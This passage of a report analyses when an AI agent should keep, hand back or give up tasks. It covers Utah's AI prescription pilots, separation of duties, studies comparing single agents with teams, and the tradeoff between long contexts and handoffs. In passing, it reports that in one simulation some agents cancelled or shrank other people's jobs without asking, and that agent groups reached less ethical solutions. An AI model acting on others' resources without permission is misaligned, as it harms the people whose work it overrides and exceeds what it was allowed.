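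Licences are more common in the work that might otherwise suit an agent. In management, professional and related occupations, 30.5% of workers held one. The share was 17.7% for the management, business and financial jobs in that group, which implies about 40% for the professional jobs. Those include nursing and teaching as well as law.

These percentages count people who hold a licence, so they do not show how much work the law bars an agent from doing. Licensed people spend much of the day on tasks that anyone may do. A lawyer needs a licence to represent a client in court but not to put documents in date order. The percentages also leave out authority that requires no licence, such as a manager's power to approve a budget.

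### Utah's prescription trials

Utah has gone further than most places in letting AI perform a licensed act. A state office can adjust a rule for one company for a limited time, and it has used this power to let an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions since January 2026. The system confirms a patient's identity, checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription and asks about the patient's medical history. It then recommends a renewal or refers the patient to a doctor. It covers about 190 drugs and may not start a patient on a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

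In the first phase, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches a pharmacist. In the second, the system sends renewals straight to the pharmacist, and the company checks a 10% sample.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months, all in its first phase. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time. The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a physician. Reviewers considered 31% of these referrals too cautious, so roughly 9% of all requests went to a physician unnecessarily.

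These figures are encouraging, but the test was weak. The sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has since begun an independent review. The 97% figure makes the AI look better than a single review would, because a second physician saw only the cases the first had not approved, which could only raise the total. The physicians also judged each case from information the AI had gathered, so their agreement is little evidence that it asked the right questions. The American College of Physicians made a related objection, that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

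The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) also objected in a letter of April 20, complaining that it had heard of the agreement only afterwards and calling for the program's immediate suspension. The state kept the program going but set up a working group with the board. It also made the terms stricter. Originally the whole pilot could advance after 250 prescriptions, but now each group of medicines has to reach 250 separately.

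Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). The Utah Office of AI Policy rejects this description in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Every prescription goes out under a human physician's name and licence, and the company must either carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or insure itself. The office is right about the legal form, but Bressman's description is closer to what happens in the second phase, because no physician reads most renewals before the pharmacist receives them.

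In the first phase, the AI system prepares each renewal and hands it back for a physician's approval. In the second, it completes routine renewals itself and hands back only the difficult ones. The verdict on the same system therefore changes because the state allows it to do more, even if the model does not improve. Doctronic employs the physicians, so the agent recruits nobody in either phase. The state requires companies to treat handing a case to a person as the system working correctly, and it writes the agreements so that companies gain nothing by handing over fewer cases.

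### Rules that require a second party

Many organisations divide a sensitive process so that nobody can complete it alone, a practice known as separation of duties. For example, one employee enters a payment and another approves it. Accountants who keep a company's books may not also act as its independent auditors, and researchers do not referee their own papers.

The benefit of a second check depends on how often the checker misses a mistake. If the preparer makes an error with probability *p*, and the checker misses it with probability *q*, a bad payment goes out with probability *pq*. For example, if a clerk gets one payment in 1,000 wrong and an independent approver misses one error in ten, one payment in 10,000 goes out wrong. An agent that checks its own work will have a higher *q*, because whatever misled it the first time may mislead it again. If it misses 60% of its own errors,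 it must get no more than one payment in 6,000 wrong to match the two employees.

Where honest mistakes are the only concern, a very accurate agent could make up for the lack of a separate checker. Accuracy isn't enough where fraud is a concern, because an agent that almost never mistypes an amount might still believe a forged invoice. If one party can both enter and approve a payment, a criminal has to corrupt or deceive only that party.

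Delegating would not help much when a rule requires a second party to approve payments. A subagent that approves the lead agent's payments usually runs on the same model and takes its instructions from the agent it is supposed to check. The principal could appoint a separate AI system as the checker, but then the first agent would not be delegating. Whether that system satisfies the rule depends on the rule's wording. If the rule specifies a human approver or an outside audit firm, an AI system would not satisfy it.

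### Will these limits last?

People who expect these limits to fade can point to Utah. Nine months after the first AI renewals, the state authorised Nolla Health to let AI issue initial prescriptions for acne. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two physicians must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. The AI then prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards. Later, a physician reviews only a 10% monthly sample, plus any case with a side effect or an escalation. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Supporters argue that prescribing laws were written when only people could do the work.

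The opposing view is that these rules exist to make someone answerable, and that better AI does not remove that need. A physician can lose a licence and a witness who lies can go to prison, but neither threat has an obvious equivalent for a model. Even with a physician's name on each prescription, it can be unclear who is responsible. A March analysis in JAMA Health Forum of the Doctronic pilot credited the state with meaningful guardrails but found questions of accountability unresolved, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

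Accountability does not by itself require a human to do the work or hold the licence, since the law already makes companies pay for the harm they cause. A legislature could license an AI service on the condition that its maker carries enough insurance, and Utah already requires the insurance. So far, though, Utah has relaxed the requirement that a physician look at each prescription but still requires a physician to be responsible for it. If other places do the same, one licensed person will be able to cover far more of an agent's work, and the agent will be able to keep many tasks it now has to hand back.

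That reasoning applies much less to oaths and independent checks. A legislature could let an agent approve its own payments, but this would abolish the independent check. It could also let an AI system testify about what the system recorded, but that would not replace the testimony of a person who was there.

### Verdicts

A principal can grant access and consent in advance, so the agent can *keep* a task that needs only these. If a step requires someone else to vouch for the work or check it independently, the agent should *prepare and hand back* the work. The agent has to *give up* a task that consists almost entirely of such a step.

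| Task | What it needs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering stock from a company's account | Access and a spending limit | Keep |
| Accepting a supplier's standard terms | Consent given in advance | Keep |
| Renewing a prescription that a physician must review | A licensed person's approval | Prepare and hand back |
| Preparing supplier payments under dual approval | A second party | Prepare and hand back |
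| Drafting a witness statement | The witness's oath | Prepare and hand back |
| Giving evidence as an eyewitness | The person who was there | Give up |

Handing a task back takes longer when the principal has to find the right person first, as with the building survey. The agent can reduce the delay by collecting the documents that need a signature and sending them together, with a note of what the signatory should check in each.

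## How one agent compares with a team on the same task

Many tasks, such as fixing a bug, editing a contract or planning a budget, don't need a body or anyone else's signature. One agent can do these from start to finish without delegating, but a buyer may still prefer a team that does them better, faster or more cheaply. Researchers have often compared one agent with a team, and their results seem to conflict, partly because they didn't all hold the same things fixed.

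### What to hold fixed

Suppose a developer reports that a team of five agents answers 70% of a set of legal questions correctly, while one agent answers 60%. If the team wrote 50,000 tokens per question and the single agent wrote 10,000, the team's lead could come from teamwork or from more thinking. The developer can find out by letting the single agent write 50,000 tokens too. If it then also reaches 70%, the team's structure did not improve accuracy. Both sides also need the same model, tools and instructions for the comparison to be fair.

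The tasks have to match as well. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports that single agents used 121,000 tokens per run on average and teams used 63,000. But most of the single agents' tasks were of the type that uses the most tokens in the benchmark, so these averages are weak evidence of which arrangement uses fewer tokens on the same task.

A budget can limit thinking tokens (those a model writes while reasoning before it answers), all tokens, steps, money or time. Two systems can be equal on one of these measures and far apart on another. For example, five agents working in parallel for an hour take no longer than one agent working for an hour, but they may use five times as many tokens.

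Equal budgets show whether teamwork itself helps. A buyer who wants a bug fixed cares about quality, price and delivery time, and doesn't mind how many tokens went into the fix. A simple way to combine the three is:

net value = *qV* − *p* − *dt*

Here *V* is what a perfect result is worth to the buyer, *q* is the share of that value the system delivers on average, *p* is its price, *t* is the time it takes, and *d* is the cost of each hour's delay. Suppose an agent delivers 60% for $2 and a team delivers 80% for $6, equally fast. The team is the better buy if 0.2*V* exceeds the extra $4, which happens when *V* is more than $20. Much professional work is worth far more than that, so a team that uses tokens wastefully can still be the better buy if its gain in quality is real.

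### Questions with one right answer

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave one agent and several kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens. They used multi-hop questions, which require a chain of facts, such as the birthplace of the founder of the company that built a certain ship. They also give a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to do at least as well:

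1. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything in the single agent's context, and *M* the messages that members of a team pass to each other.
2. The team writes *M* from *C*, so the messages can lose information about *Y* but cannot add any. This is the data processing inequality, *I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*), where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another.
3. An agent that has *C* could write the same messages itself and then answer from them exactly as the team would.
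4. So for every way of answering from *M*, there is an equally accurate way of answering from *C*. The lowest achievable error rate with the full context is no higher than with the messages: *P*<sub>e</sub>(*C*) ≤ *P*<sub>e</sub>(*M*).

Tran and Kiela say that the conclusion holds only for an agent that makes perfect use of its whole context. The second step also assumes that the team has no other source of information. A subagent that searches the web can report new information, which the single agent can get only by running the same search, and that takes time and tokens. The argument explains why splitting a fixed body of material is risky, but it can't show how real agents compare.

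The experiments used Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The team that came closest to the single agent's score was sequential. In this design, a planner breaks the question into steps, several workers share the thinking-token budget and pass their results along, and a final agent writes the answer. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% correct across all models and both question sets, compared with 37.9% for the sequential team. Raising the budget to 10,000 tokens barely changed either score.

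Other teams came closer to the single agent, including debate, in which two agents answer separately and criticise each other before a third decides. Debate scored 38.8% with 1,000 tokens and 42.0% with 10,000, almost level with the single agent's 42.6%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder question set, debate outscored the single agent at most token budgets. Teams also clearly outscored the single agent when the budget was 100 tokens, which is too few for either to reason usefully.

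Both systems were allowed 1,000 tokens, but the single agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote fewer than 300 in a typical answer, and the sequential team wrote about twice as many. The team still did worse. Of 1,175 questions, the single agent got 124 right that the team got wrong, and the team got 72 right that the single agent got wrong. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other candidates per question. This sometimes turned up an answer the single agent had missed, but it also led the team away from the question. In 23 cases the team reached the right answer in its reasoning but left it out of its reply.

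Tran and Kiela also tested what happens when an agent can't use its whole context, by damaging the text before Qwen3 read it. The single agent stayed ahead when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the sequential team was clearly better at 70%. Deleting tokens or adding irrelevant sentences did not cause this reversal. Corrupting text is an artificial test, but models also lose accuracy in very long contexts, so the single agent's advantage may shrink there.

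A recurring problem for teams is that they find a right answer and then abandon it. Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, looked at 371 school maths problems on which they could compare a team's first answer with its final one. Discussion changed 36 answers from right to wrong and only 6 from wrong to right.

That team, ChatEval, was one of six published designs that Fu and colleagues compared with a single agent. All ran on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, and answered 3,302 questions from ten benchmarks three times. The single agent averaged 76.7%. Five teams scored between 67.9% and 74.9%, and the sixth, EvoAgent, reached 79.7%. EvoAgent, which improves its agents' instructions as it runs, used 27% more tokens than the single agent. About two-thirds of its extra correct answers came from one benchmark of reasoning puzzles.

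Fu and colleagues set the same limit on steps per run for every design but let the number of runs vary, so token use differed widely. Three of the five losing teams used less than half as many tokens as the single agent, and may have lost simply because they did less reasoning. That can't explain the losses of the other two, Debate and ChatEval, which used 1.4 and 4.3 times as many tokens as the single agent.

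In the same study, a team clearly beat the single agent on GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks that involve searching the web and reading files. The team, a design called Jarvis, solved 46.7% of the tasks, compared with 37.6% for the single agent, and used fewer tokens. This result comes from one run. The "single agent" could also pass web research to a helper that had up to ten steps of its own, so by the lenient definition it was delegating too.

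The best evidence for teams at equal computation comes from a workshop paper at ACL, a leading language-technology conference. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, gave Llama 3.1 70B a sample of 1,000 multiple-choice questions. One plain attempt per question scored 64.3%. With up to about 20 times that much computation, the best results were:

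- 68.7% for self-consistency, which takes the most common of several answers.
- 70.0% for debate.
- 71.4% for a mixture of agents, in which several copies of the model draft answers, each copy then reads all the drafts and writes a better one, and a last copy combines the results.

An agent that repeatedly criticised and revised its own answer did worse than one that answered once.

With 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so debate's lead over self-consistency could easily be chance. The mixture's lead is more convincing but still small. Llama 3.1 is also an older model that its makers did not train to reason at length, unlike the models in Tran and Kiela's tests, so giving it one long attempt was not a serious option.

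Even if the mixture's lead is real, a single agent could use the same method without delegating under the lenient definition. This mixture only samples drafts from one model, which that definition counts as the agent's own work. Debaters that each keep their own history are harder to count as one agent. The strict definition rules out both methods.

### Tasks that take many actions

Answering a question is simpler than most paid work, which involves using tools and reacting to what they return. Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks of such work. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: isolated agents whose outputs are pooled, a centralised team under a lead agent, a group that debates, and a hybrid of the last two. In total they tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement, with equal reasoning budgets.

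Using a team instead of a single agent had effects ranging from a relative gain of 80.8% to a relative loss of 70.0%. On financial analysis, the single agent's success rate was 35% and the centralised team's was 63%. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, the single agent succeeded 57% of the time and the team of isolated agents 17%. Every type of team did much better than the single agent on financial analysis and much worse on the Minecraft tasks. The average effect across all benchmarks, a loss of 0.3%, is therefore a poor guide to any particular task.

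Records of the agents' actions help explain the contrast. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, an inventory check to another and the crafting to a third, although the lookup took one step and every agent could already see the inventory. In financial analysis, separate agents could usefully read news, company filings and evidence about operations, and the lead agent could then combine their findings.

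In Kim and colleagues' general formula, adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, because there is less left to gain and coordination still uses tokens. This pattern fits 15 of the 16 model-benchmark combinations they checked on software engineering and command-line work. If it holds generally, better models will gradually make teams unnecessary for any fixed set of tasks.

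The exact threshold is uncertain, however. It comes from an estimate that the effect of more agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236*P*, where *P* measures how well one agent does compared with the average. That expression reaches zero slightly above the average, at a success rate of about 45%. But the 95% interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and values across that range would put the threshold in very different places. The 0.236 is also not statistically significant in a stricter check that accounts for the data coming from only six benchmarks. On Workbench, a set of office tasks, the debating team did slightly better than the single agent even though the single agent succeeded 63% of the time.

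The full formula has a cross-validated *R*² of 0.373, so it accounts for about 37% of the variation in success among combinations it was not fitted to. A simpler formula that uses only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the new measurements of how agents coordinate add little to the prediction. Kim and colleagues' method is better at ranking arrangements than at predicting scores, and it picks the best arrangement in 87% of held-out cases. Those cases came from the same six benchmarks, so the figure may not hold for a new kind of task.

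Kim and colleagues report that errors grow 17.2-fold in teams of isolated agents but only 4.4-fold in centralised teams, where a lead agent checks the work. These factors estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause within a run, not how often teams fail. The single agent failed on 53% of tasks, the isolated agents on 63% and the centralised teams on 54%. The error factors also did not significantly predict success once the formula included the other measurements.

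The average reasoning budget was only 4,800 tokens per attempt, and messages between agents take up a large share of a budget that small. The centralised team took 28 turns on average and the single agent took 7, so the team had far fewer tokens for reasoning in each turn. Current agents often use millions of tokens on one job, which would leave a team enough for the task even after its agents exchange messages.

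### What a team costs a buyer

*Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), by the model-testing company Vals AI, comes closer to the choice a buyer faces. Vals AI asked GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 to build 50 web applications from written specifications. Each model worked both alone and as a lead agent with up to five subagents at once, at two reasoning-effort settings. The score is the share of tests that the finished applications passed.

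| Model and effort | Score: alone / team | Cost per app: alone / team | Median minutes: alone / team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% / 84.9% | $1.22 / $3.07 | 12 / 12 |
| GPT-6 Sol, max | 89.0% / 90.4% | $4.82 / $8.54 | 38 / 28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% / 91.2% | $4.08 / $9.10 | 20 / 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 89.8% / 93.2% | $23.77 / $122 | 75 / 174 |

Teams cost between 1.8 and 5.1 times as much as single agents. Of the four differences in score, only the 7.3-point gain for Sol at medium effort was statistically significant. Vals AI ran each setup only once and may have missed real gains. For Opus at max effort, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 8.3.

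Most of the extra cost came from subagents rereading their context. Each subagent's context holds the specification and its work so far, and the provider charges for that text at every call to the model. At max effort, Opus's subagents together read a median of 224 million stored tokens per application, compared with 55 million for the single agent.

The two models also ran their teams differently. Sol's lead agent divided the application among parallel subagents within the first few minutes. Opus's lead usually began by writing an agreement on how the parts would fit together, then ran subagents to build and test them in successive waves. Working in these stages lost the time that parallel work could have saved, so Opus's teams were slower than Opus alone.

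Sol's team at medium effort costs $1.85 more than Sol alone and scores 7.3 points higher. By the formula for net value, and assuming each test is equally valuable, the team is worth buying if a fully working application is worth more than about $25, as nearly any real application would be. Opus's team at max effort costs about $98 more than Opus alone and scores 3.4 points higher. If that gain is real, by the same calculation the team would make sense for an application worth at least $2,900 to a buyer who doesn't mind waiting another 100 minutes.

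But a buyer can also change the model or the effort setting. Opus working alone at medium effort scored higher than either Sol team, and cost less than half as much as Sol's team at max effort. Sol's team at medium effort may still suit someone who wants a cheap result in 12 minutes, and Opus's team at max effort may suit someone who wants the highest score at almost any price. For most buyers in between, a single agent is the best choice in the table.

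Sol's gain is also evidence against a 45% threshold, because Sol alone already passed 78% of the tests. The comparison isn't exact, since Kim and colleagues counted completed tasks rather than passed tests and kept budgets equal. Still, it suggests that a high score for one agent doesn't rule out a gain from a team with a larger budget.

### How tightly the steps depend on each other

*When to Use Subagents* describes more precisely which tasks divide well. It treats a finished piece of work as a graph, in which each step is a point and a line connects two steps if the later one would go worse without the earlier one. A line is a bridge if removing it would split the graph into two separate parts. For example, writing a company report might include a long search for last year's sales figure. If the rest of the report uses only that figure, a single bridge connects the search to everything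 else, and a subagent can do the search and return one number. If the search also reveals that the company changed its accounting rules, later steps may depend on several findings from the search, and returning only the number is no longer enough.

Splitting at a bridge can also save tokens, because an agent rereads its earlier steps each time it acts. If every step adds one unit of text, an agent that takes 100 steps rereads 0 + 1 + ... + 99 = 4,950 units. If two agents take 50 steps each, they reread 1,225 units each, plus at most 50 for the one result that passes between them, for a total of at most 2,500. This calculation assumes that someone knows in advance where to split the task, and that the single agent doesn't save tokens by summarising its own history.

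The experiments compared a single agent with three general-purpose team designs and with SAIGE, a system that starts a subagent only where it predicts a bridge. The scores with GPT-5.6 Luna were:

| Task | One agent | General-purpose teams | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line work | 77.1 | 69.1–73.1 | 75.1 |
| Writing a code repository | 54.1 | 45.4–52.3 | 53.3 |
| In-depth research | 52.8 | 50.9–54.2 | 55.7 |
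| Everyday assistant tasks | 62.3 | 62.8–67.2 | 74.4 |

The pattern was similar with a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The single agent beat every general-purpose team on the two kinds of computer work, and most teams beat the single agent on research and everyday tasks. With both models, the general-purpose teams used more tokens than the single agent on command-line work despite the theoretical saving, evidently because the bridges are harder to find in advance than to draw afterwards.

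SAIGE is the most useful comparison for judging a non-delegating agent because it can choose to work alone. It scored within two points of the single agent on computer work and beat it on the other tasks, including by 12 points on everyday assistant work. Vals AI's teams had less choice because their lead agent had instructions to split the work and delegate each part. A good commercial system will be more like SAIGE and delegate only when that seems likely to help. On tasks where teams do badly, such a system can work alone, so a non-delegating agent can at best match its results and avoid the small overhead of deciding whether to delegate.

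### One agent for several people

Teams can also arise because several people each bring their own agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated four situations in which people's agents compete for something limited. In all four, the teams did worse than a coordinator, a single agent that receives everyone's requests.

In one scenario, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget that is too small for all their jobs. A coordinator running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result, while separate agents that could message each other achieved 30%. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. By contrast, agents running on GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without asking.

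In another situation, four programmers want their changes merged before a release, but there isn't enough capacity to test all the changes. The coordinators handled the changes almost exactly in order of value, which the teams rarely did. With Opus 5, the coordinator secured 92% of the achievable value and the team secured 81%.

The team sometimes failed even when one of its agents had all the facts. In a simulated clinic, patients' agents tried to get urgent appointments in a full calendar, which meant moving a less urgent patient. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5's coordinator handled 85% of cases successfully and the team handled 70%. In 80% of the cases the team missed, at least one agent had all the facts by the end, but it had often booked a later day to avoid moving another patient.

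Simple instructions largely fixed this. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from relatives and book before ending the call. Across all the clinic scenarios, the Opus 5 team rose from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. Only the team received the extra instructions, so the coordinator might have improved with them too. Adding a lead agent with clear priorities also raised the budget-sharing teams above the coordinator in groups of four and eight.

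So separate agents can share a resource well if someone gives them good rules. A single agent that knows everyone's requests needs fewer rules, so coordination is a promising job for an agent that doesn't delegate. A family or an office could use one to settle a shared calendar or divide a budget, if everyone is willing to tell it what they want.

### The work that suits one agent

These results suggest that an agent can do sequential work well without delegating when most steps depend on several earlier ones and every decision draws on the same material. Fixing a bug is often this kind of work, because each test result changes what is worth trying next. So is revising a contract whose definitions affect every clause, or planning a timetable in which each booking removes options for the others. If the material fits in the agent's context, the verdict is usually *keep*, and the agent will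 often be cheaper than a team.

A rough way to recognise such work is to imagine giving one piece of it to a competent stranger with a one-page brief. The piece is separable if the stranger could do it and someone else could use the result without knowing how the stranger reached it. Translating a contract's technical appendix into French would usually pass this test, but rewriting its liability clause would not, because the right wording depends on the insurance, the price and what the parties have conceded elsewhere. A task made up mostly of separable pieces is more likely to be *keep at a cost*, and how much the cost matters depends on the task's value and the buyer's deadline.

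The single agents in these studies were ordinary models that had not been trained to avoid delegating, so the results may not carry over exactly. There is also evidence that teams can succeed on work that looks tightly linked. In simulations of a consultancy and a software team, Anthropic found that groups of agents reached more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) describes DELM, a system in which several agents work from a common context. In its test, agents running Claude Opus 5.5 had two hours to rebuild a whole program from the compiled version and the documentation. On one program, a single agent passed 34% of the hidden tests and two agents passed 41%. Four agents matched the single agent's final score in about an hour. On a second program, two agents finished 8 points ahead of one.

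DELM's comparison covered only two programs, and it held time fixed while letting larger teams use more tokens. But a customer with a two-hour deadline faces the same choice of whether to use more agents and tokens in the time available. An agent working alone can think harder or run on a better model, but it can't pursue two lines of work at once.

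## Tasks that need more context than one agent can hold

The third check is how much material an agent must take into account at once, and how much would be lost if it worked through the material in several contexts. Most contracts fit easily in an agent's context, but two million company emails do not. Neither does a month of work on a large program, once the context includes every file the agent opened and every test it ran.

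An agent's context has a maximum length, called the context window. Accuracy can also decline gradually as the window fills, so an agent may do badly even on a task that fits.

### Long contexts in late 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, both released in November 2026, have context windows of about a million tokens, or very roughly 700,000 words. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists Astra's window as 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists Fable's as 1 million.

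Filling the context window is expensive because providers charge for the whole context at every action. OpenAI also doubles its input prices for requests over 272,000 tokens. Even at its discounted rate for text it has already stored, the input for one action costs about 72 cents with 900,000 tokens in context, compared with 8 cents with 200,000.

Until recently, accuracy also fell steeply in very long contexts. MRCR v2 tests retrieval by putting eight nearly identical requests, such as for a poem about the same animal, in a long conversation and having the model reproduce its answer to a particular one. In March, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reported that near a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra on contexts of 512,000 to a million tokens.

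Finding one passage in a long context is easier than combining many. GraphWalks tests both by filling the context with a long list of connections between points in a network. Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, reports that the model scored 97.5 out of 100 with a million tokens in context when it only had to list the points that lead directly to a given one. When it had to trace paths outwards from a point, it scored 91.1 with 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with a million. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1 on the same test.

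An agent can now look up a clause in a huge file fairly reliably. It is more likely to make mistakes when its conclusion depends on connecting a series of details across the whole file, as in auditing or tracing a difficult bug.

### When a fresh context is worth a handoff

An agent whose context is filling up can carry on and accept more mistakes, or it can continue from a summary in a fresh context and accept that the summary leaves things out. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, worked out when the second option is better. They treat a task as a chain of steps that must all succeed, and use these symbols:

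- *L* is the number of steps in the task.
- *c*<sub>0</sub> is the length of the task statement, *k* is the amount of text each step adds, and *s* is the length of the summary. All three are in tokens.
- *g*(*c*) measures how likely a step is to fail with *c* tokens in context. If the probability of failure is *ε*, then *g* = −log(1 − *ε*), which is close to *ε* when failures are rare. The logarithm makes it possible to add up losses over many steps.
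- *λ* is the amount by which *g* rises for each extra token in context.
- *h* is the handoff tax, the extra loss at each handoff because the summary omits something.

The simplest case compares one growing context with a chain of fresh contexts that each do a single step:

1. At step *t*, the growing context holds *c*<sub>0</sub> + *kt* tokens. A fresh context holds only *c*<sub>0</sub> + *s* + *k*, however far the task has got.
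2. If *g* rises in a straight line, the growing context's loss at step *t* is *λ*(*k*(*t* − 1) − *s*) higher than the fresh one's. Anchan and Sen call this difference the attention tax.
3. The chain pays *h* at each of its *L* − 1 handoffs.
4. Adding up the attention tax from the second step onwards and subtracting the handoffs gives the chain's total advantage, *D*(*L*) = (*L* − 1)(½*λkL* − *λs* − *h*).
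5. The advantage is positive once *L* exceeds 2(*h* + *λs*)/(*λk*). The first whole number of steps at which the chain wins is therefore *L*\* = ⌊2(*h* + *λs*)/(*λk*)⌋ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding down. (If the formula gives 1, the answer is 2, since a one-step task has no handoff.)

Anchan and Sen illustrate this with an agent that checks a ledger one transaction at a time. The task statement is 1,000 tokens long, each transaction adds 400 and a summary takes 300. They use plausible but unmeasured values, *g*(*c*) = 0.002 + 0.000005*c* and *h* = 0.02. A fresh context then fails on about 1% of steps, while a single growing context fails 5% of the time at the 22nd transaction and 19% at the 100th. The formula gives 2(0.02 + 0.0015)/0.002 = 21.5, so the chain does better from 22 transactions upwards.

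Handing off after every transaction is wasteful, however. For long tasks, the best number of steps per context is about √(2*h*/(*λk*)), which here is 4.5. On a ledger of 100 transactions, handing off after every four or five gets the whole ledger right about 16% of the time. Handing off after every transaction succeeds about 5% of the time, and using one growing context succeeds about once in 50,000 attempts. Handing off less often also makes handoffs worthwhile on much shorter tasks, because fewer are needed. With these figures, an agent that starts a new context after four transactions does slightly better on a ledger of eight than one that continues in the same context.

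When an agent should hand off depends heavily on how its accuracy declines as its context grows. If a longer context does no harm, as in Tran and Kiela's argument for single agents, every handoff is a loss. If accuracy holds up to some length and then falls, an agent should fill its context to roughly that point before handing off. A small decline that levels off can still justify fresh contexts, because a handoff does harm once but improves accuracy at every step until the next one.

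The model requires every step to succeed, so it often overstates the harm an error does. An agent that writes software can run its tests, find a mistake it made an hour ago and fix it, whereas the ledger agent in this model can't correct its mistakes. For work in which mistakes can be fixed, the formula is more useful for identifying what affects success (how fast the context grows, how quickly accuracy falls and how much a summary loses) than for predicting success rates.

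### The ledger experiment

Anchan and Sen also ran an experiment with simulated ledgers. The agent had to track a running balance through deposits, withdrawals, fees and temporary holds. Some entries released an earlier hold or reversed an earlier payment but gave only its number, so the agent had to find the amount earlier in its context or in a note.

One system worked through each ledger in a single conversation. The other started a new conversation after every five transactions, with a note from the previous conversation listing the balance, the open holds and the last twelve transactions. Both used gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download, on the same 100 ledgers at each length.

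In the growing conversation, the model got 2.7% of steps wrong with under 2,000 tokens in context. That share rose to 11.2% at 8,000 to 10,000 tokens, 29.4% at 20,000 to 25,000, and 70.7% at 36,000 to 45,000.

Anchan and Sen measured the handoff tax separately. They ran twelve transactions, then ran the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once starting from a note. Excluding fees, the model failed on 5.2% of steps when it continued the conversation and 2.0% when it started from the note, because the note left it with much less text in context. Once they removed that advantage, the estimated loss from the handoff itself was about 0.036 on the scale of *h*. The 95% interval runs from −0.10 to 0.18, so it is unclear whether these handoffs lost anything.

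These measurements put the crossover at about 10 transactions, with a plausible range from 6 to 27. Anchan and Sen tested ledgers of 20, 50 and 100. Here is the share they predicted each system would get right, followed by the share it did:

| Transactions | One growing context: predicted / actual | Fresh context every five: predicted / actual |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% / 50% | 61% / 69% |
| 50 | 1% / 6% | 27% / 24% |
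| 100 | 0% / 0% | 7% / 11% |

A ledger counts as right here if every step except the fees was correct and every note passed on the balance unchanged. Fees are excluded because they are a percentage of the balance, so one early mistake would make all the later fees wrong too. The final balance was also exactly right more often with fresh contexts, at 64% versus 49% for 20 transactions and 10% versus zero for 100.

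Fresh contexts were also cheaper to run because the model read fewer tokens. At 100 transactions, it read 200,000 tokens per ledger with fresh contexts and 2 million with a growing conversation, while the two systems wrote about the same number.

The prediction for fresh contexts is more impressive, since it was within nine percentage points at every length and used no data from those runs. The single-context prediction used failure rates from the same runs it was supposed to predict. Anchan and Sen settled the details of their analysis after all the runs had finished, and every ledger they tested was longer than the predicted crossover, so they did not observe the crossover itself.

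The numbers themselves will not apply to a commercial agent, because the tested model was small, ran at low reasoning effort and could write at most 512 tokens per step. A current frontier model should decline far more slowly, and would probably write a short script to add up the ledger.

### What kind of text does the harm

An earlier pilot by Anchan and Sen shows how much the decline depends on the material. They gave the same small model arithmetic problems preceded by up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose. The model gave a wrong number 5.5% of the time with almost no text before the problem and 6.0% of the time with the most, a difference that chance could easily explain.

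The prompt also began with an instruction to end the response with the answer on a line in a fixed format. The model always included that line when the context was short, but omitted it in 51 responses (25.5%) at 63,000 tokens. The number was still right in 47 of those responses, but a program that relied on the line would have rejected all 51.

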